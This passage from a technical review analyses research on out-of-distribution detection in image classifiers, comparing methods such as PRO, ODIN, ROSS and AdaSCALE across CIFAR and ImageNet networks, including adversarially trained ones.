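Much of the ensembles' loss in detection performance under PRO also comes from MNIST. For the LRR-CARD-Deck, PRO raises the FPR95 of MSP on MNIST from 19.84% to 28.76%, but raises the average over the other five sets by only 0.2 points. For the Binary-CARD-Deck, the average without MNIST still rises by 2.0 points.

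### Why the ensembles may hide a difference

The detection scores give almost identical results on the ensembles. MSP, entropy, GEN and the energy score all have an FPR95 of 27.76% for the LRR-CARD-Deck and CIFAR-100 images. On the single LRR network, MSP and the energy score differ by 23 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity to ensembling.

A more specific cause is likely. Diffenderfer and colleagues describe an ensemble that averages its members' class probabilities. If the detector then treats these averages as logits, it applies the softmax a second time. The averages lie between 0 and 1, so with ten classes the new top probability can never exceed

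e / (e + 9) ≈ 0.232

When the averaged top probability is close to 1, all four scores depend almost entirely on how far it is below 1. They therefore rank confident images in the same order, which would explain the identical FPR95 figures.

A second softmax would remove the information that helped PRO most on the single LRR network. PRO's FPR95 there was about 20% with GEN and temperature-scaled MSP, but higher, about 26%, with plain MSP and entropy. GEN magnifies very small probabilities, and a high temperature makes MSP follow the logits. After a second softmax, no probability is very small and the original logits are lost. Computing GEN for each member network and averaging the results would show whether the ensembles lack a difference in stability or this way of scoring hides it.

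### Lowering and raising scores on the same networks

Comparing PRO with ODIN gives another indication. If robust training widens the difference between OOD and ID logit changes, the gap in AUROC between lowering and raising the scores should grow. The table again uses PRO with temperature-scaled MSP for lowering, ODIN for raising and the energy score as a rough substitute for the unperturbed score:

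| Network | Score lowered (PRO) | Energy score | Score raised (ODIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ResNet-18 | 91.48 | 90.00 | 86.26 |
| LRR | 94.78 | 91.39 | 78.77 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 93.22 | 93.09 | 88.76 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 93.50 | 93.67 | 93.52 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 92.11 | 92.61 | 92.55 |

The gap between lowering and raising is 16 points for the LRR network, about 5 for the default model, and about 4 for the AugMix ResNeXt. The direction of the perturbation hardly matters for the ensembles.

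These figures are evidence of a real difference in the LRR network's logits. Most of the extra gap comes from ODIN. On house numbers, for example, ODIN's AUROC is only 66.60%, compared with 88.42% for the energy score and 96.76% for PRO. But the gap does not widen for the ResNeXt, despite its AugMix training. The comparison is also imperfect because the search can give PRO and ODIN different step lengths.

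### Adversarial training without a perturbation at test time

RobustBench lists networks that resist attacks separately from networks that resist corruption. When its paper appeared, it had 39 CIFAR-10 networks for attacks that change each pixel value by a limited amount, and seven for common corruptions. Running PRO on some of the 39 attack-resistant networks would test the prediction by Chen and colleagues much more directly than running it on the LRR network does.

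The *RobustBench* paper tested how well robustly trained networks detect unperturbed OOD images with MSP, using CIFAR-100, house numbers and Textures as OOD sets. These networks generally detected OOD images less well than ordinary networks. Extra training data improved detection for an ordinary network but did not similarly improve it for the robust ones. However, networks trained against perturbations limited in total length, rather than in the change to each pixel value, detected OOD images about as well as ordinary networks.

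These results do not contradict the claim that OOD scores shift more than ID scores. An adversarially trained network could have very stable ID scores and still give many OOD images the same scores as ID images. PRO might then separate the two groups, but the unperturbed MSP it starts from would separate them less well.

Adversarial training also puts typical ID images on a steeper part of the softmax, because it lowers the network's confidence. *RobustBench* reports that most of the networks trained against pixel-limited attacks are underconfident, meaning they assign lower probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Their confidence is off by 21% on average, compared with 4% for the ordinary network.

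For example, *Better the Devil you Know* reports an average confidence on correctly classified test images of 0.98 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.93 for an adversarially trained network of the same type. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.020 at 0.98 and 0.065 at 0.93, so the same small change in the logits would move MSP over three times as far at the lower confidence. Adversarial training therefore has to reduce the logit changes by more than a factor of three to make the MSP of such an image steadier.

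Robust training may also change the slope for OOD images, so comparing average MSP shifts before and after it would mix changes in confidence with changes in stability.

### Attacks on an adversarially trained network

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked both ID and OOD images on a wide residual network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks of 8/255. They attacked each test image with the same budget and tried to make the network predict a particular wrong class. For OOD images, the target could be any class other than the current prediction.

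They chose the target either at random or as the class that the network considered least likely. The table gives the share of attacks that reached the target, in percent, and the average MSP. The last column covers only successful attacks with a random target:

| Starting images | MSP before | Random target reached | Least likely target reached | MSP after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 0.93 | 22.9 | 5.1 | 0.81 |
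| ImageNet | 0.74 | 44.9 | 4.9 | 0.78 |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 0.75 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 0.79 |
| Internet photographs | 0.74 | 46.3 | 12.2 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise images | 0.52 | 87.9 | 7.1 | 0.86 |
| MNIST digits | 0.81 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.60 |

Attacks with a random target succeeded about twice as often on OOD photographs as on ID images, and almost four times as often on noise images. On an ordinary network of the same type, they succeeded close to 100% of the time on both ID and OOD images. Adversarial training therefore protected ID images much better than most OOD images, as the training-coverage explanation predicts.

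The result concerns the predicted class, not the detection score. OOD photographs start with a lower MSP, so many probably have a smaller logit margin and need a smaller change to switch class. The experiment does not compare ID and OOD images with the same starting margin, so it cannot show whether the OOD logits changed more than the ID logits.

For photographs, average MSP differs less before and after a successful attack on OOD images than on ID images. It is 0.04 to 0.06 higher after the attack for OOD images and 0.12 lower for ID images. These differences are not exact score shifts, because the averages before and after the attack cover different images. But they show that an attack can change the class of an OOD image without changing its detection score much. On noise images, average MSP rises from 0.52 to 0.86, so those attacks would also mislead a detector.

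The attack's success rate also depends on the target class. For noise images, it falls from 87.9% with a random target to 7.1% with the least likely one. A random target is the least likely class in about one case out of nine, so the other eight classes must have an average success rate of about 98%. A slight perturbation can therefore almost always change the network's prediction for a noise image to one of these eight classes, but rarely to the least likely one. For ImageNet photographs, attacks targeting the least likely class succeed no more often than they do for ID images.

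MNIST digits are again the exception. They are OOD for this network, but attacks on them succeed less often than attacks on ID images. Lack of training coverage alone cannot explain this, and Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the structure of the digit images could be responsible. PRO, ODIN and ROSS also found digits to be unusually stable, although they used other networks and much smaller perturbations or random noise.

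Sehwag and colleagues tested two further kinds of robust network. One was trained on CIFAR-10 with a method that provably limits the loss under perturbations of up to 2/255, and its accuracy on clean images was only 66.2%. With perturbations of up to 8/255, attacks with a random target succeeded on 15.1% of ID images, 26.4% of VOC12 photographs and 29.1% of noise images. Attacks again succeeded more often on OOD images than on ID images, but the difference was smaller than before.

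The other network was adversarially trained on handwritten digits. Attacks reached a random target for only 1.5% of digit images, but for at least 95% of photographs and noise images. However, digits also resisted attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, where they were OOD, so part of the stability may come from the digit images themselves.

### Adding perturbed OOD images to training

If OOD images are fragile because training does not cover their surroundings, then attacking some OOD images during training should make them more stable. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by giving the CIFAR-10 network an eleventh class, called "background", for OOD images. They trained it with a combined loss:

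total loss = α · (loss on attacked ID images) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked OOD images)

The correct label for every OOD image was the background class, and α set the weight of each part. They used 5,000 OOD images from one source at a time.

After the network had trained on 5,000 ImageNet images, less than half a percent of the dataset, attacks on ImageNet photographs reached their target in 7.4% of cases, down from 44.9%. That rate is also lower than the 22.9% for ID images on the original adversarially trained network. A small sample was therefore enough to protect new images from the same source. Sehwag and colleagues found that the protection could extend to OOD sets that the training did not include.

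The fall supports the training-coverage explanation, but it could also have another cause. An OOD image that the new network confidently assigns to the background class starts far from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. An attack might fail because of this distance, even if the logits move as much as before. Separating the two effects requires a network trained on the same OOD images without attacks.

In the noise experiments by Hein and colleagues, described earlier, training on unperturbed noise images lowered the scores of noise images, but those scores stayed low under attack only when the model was trained on attacked noise.

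The *RobustBench* paper also mentions a network that Augustin and colleagues trained for both robust accuracy and OOD detection under the worst perturbation. It detected unperturbed OOD images better than ordinary networks did. Robustness therefore does not require the weaker detection seen in other adversarially trained networks.

Training that covers OOD images would probably make PRO less useful. PRO helps when OOD scores start too high but fall easily, whereas this training is meant to keep them low from the start. The instability that helps PRO also makes OOD scores easier for an attacker to raise.

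## More classes: CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models

OOD scores are most clearly more fragile than ID scores on CIFAR-10. On networks that distinguish more classes, the difference shrinks and sometimes reverses. Chen and colleagues found that PRO's gains also shrink as the number of classes grows, which they attribute to ID scores becoming less stable.

### Larger shifts for ID images

Chen and colleagues used the same gradient step of 0.001, about 0.06 of a grey level, on networks with different numbers of classes. On the CIFAR-10 network, the MSP shifts of ID images clustered around zero. ID scores moved further on networks with more classes.

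ID images seem to fall into two groups on ImageNet networks. In the plots for the default network and for one trained with PixMix, a data-augmentation method, many ID scores barely change, but a notable share fall sharply. The softmax slope could produce this pattern if the network is confident about the images in the first group and unsure about those in the second. Plotting each image's shift against its original MSP would test this, but Chen and colleagues show only the distribution of shifts.

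Their explanation is that larger models are more vulnerable to perturbations. A simpler one is that the softmax is steeper for ID images when there are more classes. Suppose the top logit leads every other logit by 8, and a perturbation reduces that lead to 7:

| Number of classes | MSP before | MSP after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.968 | 0.917 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.749 | 0.523 | 0.226 |

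The logits change equally in each row, but MSP falls 44 times as far with 1,000 classes as with 10, because many small probabilities add up. Training can compensate by giving the top class a larger lead, so the real ratio may be much smaller. But networks are usually less accurate with more classes, and their ID predictions tend to be less confident too. Chen and colleagues don't report their networks' average ID confidence, so we can't separate the two explanations using their plot.

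ImageNet networks also take larger images, usually 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image. A signed step changes all of them. If the score were as sensitive to each value as it is for a CIFAR image, it would move 49 times as far, but each pixel of a larger image probably matters less.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a cleaner comparison because their images are the same size and OpenOOD uses a ResNet-18 for both. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, researchers could train one architecture on 10, 50 and 100 of the CIFAR-100 classes and compare how far the logits move.

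PRO loses its advantage only if ID logits fall about as far as OOD logits among images with similar original scores. Larger ID shifts alone do not explain why PRO helps less, because a steeper softmax could produce them without changing how the images rank. Detection results are therefore more informative than the size of the ID shifts.

### Detection on CIFAR-100

The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, in percent, for OpenOOD's default CIFAR-100 network:

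| OOD test set | MSP | MSP with PRO | GEN | GEN with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 58.91 / 78.47 | 60.84 / 78.75 | 58.87 / 79.38 | 59.83 / 79.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 50.70 / 82.07 | 51.36 / 82.82 | 49.98 / 83.25 | 49.62 / 83.47 |
| MNIST (far) | 57.23 / 76.08 | 62.38 / 73.31 | 53.92 / 78.29 | 58.07 / 75.80 |
| SVHN (far) | 59.07 / 78.42 | 48.30 / 84.35 | 55.45 / 81.41 | 46.81 / 85.51 |
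| Textures (far) | 61.88 / 77.32 | 66.45 / 75.91 | 61.23 / 78.74 | 63.45 / 77.85 |
| Places365 (far) | 56.62 / 79.22 | 57.00 / 79.47 | 56.25 / 80.28 | 56.18 / 80.07 |
| Average of six | 57.40 / 78.60 | 57.72 / 79.10 | 55.95 / 80.23 | 55.66 / 80.32 |

On average, PRO makes almost no difference, because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. It improves the AUROC of MSP by 5.9 points on house numbers but lowers it by an average of 0.6 points over the other five sets, mainly because of MNIST and Textures. House-number scores therefore still fall further than ID scores of similar size, but most other OOD images show little sign of this.

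The near-OOD gains mostly disappear on CIFAR-100. PRO lowered the near-OOD FPR95 of MSP by 13.0 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. Too small a perturbation is unlikely to be the cause, since the example settings for MSP on CIFAR-100 are five steps of 0.001, over five times the total perturbation used on CIFAR-10.

Robust training does not restore the gains. PRO with GEN improves FPR95 by 23.0 points on the CIFAR-10 version of LRR, the pruned network described in the previous section, but by only 0.5 points on the CIFAR-100 version, where AUROC falls by 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues write that PRO helps more on a robust CIFAR-100 network, comparing the default network with the LRR-CARD-Deck ensemble. Their claim holds for near-OOD AUROC, which PRO with GEN raises by 0.6 points on the ensemble and 0.05 points on the default network. But on far-OOD images, PRO with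 GEN lowers the ensemble's AUROC by 0.7 points.

Changing the score's formula helps more than perturbing the image. On all five CIFAR-100 networks in the supplement, the entropy score without perturbation has a higher average AUROC than MSP with PRO (79.70% versus 79.10% on the default network). PRO can still improve the entropy score, most of all on a ResNeXt trained with AugMix, where AUROC rises from 80.05% to 81.43%, but over four-fifths of that gain comes from images of house numbers.

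### Detection on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues give detailed results for four ImageNet networks:

| Training and OOD images | MSP | MSP with PRO | Entropy | Entropy with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, near | 65.68 / 76.02 | 65.00 / 76.90 | 64.96 / 77.38 | 64.55 / 77.66 |
| PixMix, near | 65.89 / 76.86 | 63.36 / 77.66 | 64.69 / 78.38 | 61.71 / 78.80 |
| AugMix, near | 64.45 / 77.49 | 63.49 / 78.21 | 63.16 / 78.78 | 62.41 / 79.01 |
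| RegMixup, near | 65.33 / 77.04 | 64.59 / 77.58 | 63.69 / 78.24 | 63.52 / 78.26 |
| Default, far | 51.45 / 85.23 | 52.87 / 85.54 | 47.86 / 88.01 | 46.57 / 87.85 |
| PixMix, far | 51.11 / 85.63 | 47.20 / 87.15 | 46.16 / 88.41 | 41.78 / 88.49 |
| AugMix, far | 46.94 / 86.67 | 47.77 / 87.01 | 41.81 / 89.41 | 39.85 / 89.24 |
| RegMixup, far | 48.91 / 86.31 | 50.87 / 86.20 | 41.90 / 88.95 | 41.73 / 88.90 |

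PRO raises the near-OOD AUROC of MSP by less than one point on each of the four networks. The entropy score without perturbation again has a higher AUROC than MSP with PRO in every row. Adding PRO to the entropy score improves near-OOD AUROC by at most 0.4 points and lowers far-OOD AUROC on three of the four networks. With GEN, PRO lowers AUROC in seven of the eight cases.

For temperature-scaled MSP on the default network, far-OOD AUROC rises from 87.56% to 89.61% with PRO. The higher temperature very likely produces this gain, and the perturbation probably contributes nothing. The example setting uses a temperature of 10 and a single step of 0.00001, about 0.0006 of a grey level. The largest logit, used as a score without any perturbation, reaches 89.57%.

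The training methods in the table, AugMix, PixMix and RegMixup, alter only the training images, and none of them is adversarial training. PixMix blends the images with fractals and similar pictures, and RegMixup adds blends of two training images. PRO helps most with PixMix, lowering the far-OOD FPR95 of both scores by about four points. This suggests that the choice of training images matters, but the table has only one network for each method.

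Chen and colleagues also plot results for NoisyMix and SIN, two networks that they call adversarially robust. Both had worse softmax scores, particularly for near-OOD images. However, these networks are not adversarially trained either. NoisyMix is trained with random noise and blended images to improve robustness to common corruptions, while SIN is trained on images with altered textures so that it relies more on shape. The ImageNet results therefore do not test the prediction that adversarial training makes ID scores more stable than OOD scores.

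### Random noise reverses the order

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* reports an even larger change in its noise experiments. The table gives average AUROCs with GEN. The column without noise comes from Chen and colleagues, and its ImageNet figure combines their near-OOD and far-OOD averages.

| Network | GEN without noise | Median of noisy scores | MAD alone | ROSS |
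|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.30 | 83.73 | 70.45 | 84.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.23 | 69.85 | 34.35 | 69.83 |
| ImageNet | 84.60 | 84.18 | 38.44 | 84.21 |

A low MAD, meaning that scores vary little between noisy copies of an image, is treated as a sign that the image is ID, so an AUROC below 50% means that ID scores tend to vary more than OOD scores. Stoica and colleagues describe the separation as poor and link it to Chen and colleagues' finding that ID and OOD instability become hard to distinguish. If they were indistinguishable, AUROC would be near 50%, which is true of ImageNet's near-OOD sets (48.51% and 48.98%) but not its far-OOD sets (27.94% to 33.96%). On CIFAR-100, MNIST digits have an AUROC of only 18.15%, so the digit's score is more stable in about four out of five pairs of one digit and one ID image.

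GEN's formula can produce this reversal even if noise moves ID and OOD logits equally. GEN is sensitive to very small probabilities, and this matters more with 100 classes because a confident prediction has 99 of these probabilities. The next table shows the effect of shrinking the top logit's lead over every other logit by 1, using GEN with γ = 0.1 and all classes.

| Classes | Lead of top logit | Fall in MSP | Fall in GEN |
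|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 → 9 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3 → 2 | 0.240 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10 → 9 | 0.008 | 3.86 |
| 100 | 3 → 2 | 0.099 | 0.63 |

With ten classes, GEN falls by almost the same amount for the confident and the unsure prediction, but with 100 classes it falls six times as far for the confident one. ID images tend to get more confident predictions, so their GEN scores could look less stable on CIFAR-100 even if their logits were no more sensitive. With MSP, the unsure prediction would still look less stable, so measuring the MAD of MSP on CIFAR-100 would test this explanation. However, Stoica and colleagues report the MAD of scores other than GEN only for CIFAR-10.

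Rewarding stability helps little on the two larger problems, where ROSS and the median have almost the same AUROC. When Stoica and colleagues increased the reward λ on CIFAR-100 from 0.01 to 0.05, AUROC on MNIST fell from 71.87% to 64.53%. The larger reward probably raised the scores of the very stable digit images.

### Changes inside the network

Measurements taken before the softmax avoid the problem of the score's formula. Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, measured the activations of an ImageNet ResNet-50, meaning the 2,048 features that enter its last layer:

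1. Find the 5% of pixel values with the smallest effect on the predicted class's logit.
2. Move each of these values by 0.5 in the direction that raises that logit.
3. Run the network again and record the absolute change in each activation.
4. Add up the changes for the 1% of activations that were highest originally.

The sum, called Q, was larger on average for OOD images. Regmi describes the positions of the highest activations as unstable, but Q measures how much the originally highest activations change in size, not whether other activations overtake them.

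The softmax slope cannot explain the difference, because the activations do not depend on the softmax. OOD images also do not simply have larger activations to begin with, since the highest activations after the perturbation were larger on average for ID images. Compared with MSP shifts, these results are better evidence that ImageNet networks can respond less steadily to OOD images.

However, the perturbation is very different from PRO's. The step is about 29 grey levels if it applies to normalised images, but it changes only one pixel value in 20. Choosing these values at random worked about as well, while choosing the most influential ones worked worse. Tiny changes along the gradient and large changes to unimportant pixels may affect ID and OOD images differently.

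On its own, Q has a near-OOD AUROC of 72.32%, compared with 60.21% for MSP and 64.52% for the energy score, but its FPR95 of 79.81% is worse than theirs. The comparison favours Q because the near-OOD images include ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified. MSP does much worse here than in the tests by Chen and colleagues, which did not use ImageNet-O.

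AdaSCALE uses Q to adjust an earlier detector called SCALE. SCALE multiplies an image's activations by a factor that depends on how concentrated they are in the largest values, then computes the energy score. AdaSCALE uses a smaller factor for images with a large Q. It also limits Q's influence with a correction based on the size of the perturbed activations. On the ResNet-50, near-OOD AUROC is 74.20% for SCALE, 77.82% when Q alone sets the factor and 78.98% with the correction.

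The 3.6-point gain from Q suggests that the activation changes contain information that SCALE does not use. But Regmi did not test whether another function of the unperturbed activations could provide the same information, and AdaSCALE has settings that SCALE lacks. Comparing Q for ID and OOD images with similar original activations would be a stronger test.

Unlike PRO, AdaSCALE gains more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Across two CIFAR-100 architectures, it raised SCALE's average near-OOD AUROC by only 0.35 points, compared with 4.8 points on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Regmi chose most of the settings using that ResNet-50, which may explain part of the gap. Still, having more classes does not necessarily remove the difference between ID and OOD images.

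Regmi also tested AdaSCALE on an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50. AdaSCALE reached a near-OOD AUROC of 80.68%, compared with 76.10% for SCALE. Its 4.6-point lead is about the same as on the ordinary network. If adversarial training had greatly widened the difference in stability, one might expect a larger lead.

This is only indirect evidence, because Regmi reports detection results, not shifts in scores or activations. The strength of the training is also unclear. Regmi gives the budget as 0.05 but does not say whether it limits each pixel value or the total length of the perturbation. A total length of 0.05, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, would change each value by only 0.03 of a grey level. Training with such a weak attack might have little effect on stability.

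### CLIP under image noise

CLIP, which compares images with written class names, is less affected by ordinary image noise. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that uses CLIP to compare each image with descriptions of the ID classes and of unrelated objects. Noise and other common image corruptions barely changed its detection performance, but rewording the descriptions could change it considerably.

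AUROC would not change if noise lowered every score by the same amount, so stable performance does not show that the scores are stable. The result also applies only to ordinary image corruption, since Fort's attacks defeated a CLIP detector with changes of one grey level.

CLIP could help separate the effect of the number of classes from the other differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because researchers can change its list of class names without retraining the network or changing the images. If a perturbation shifted ID scores more with a longer list but moved the image features by the same amount, the cause would have to be how the score combines the classes.
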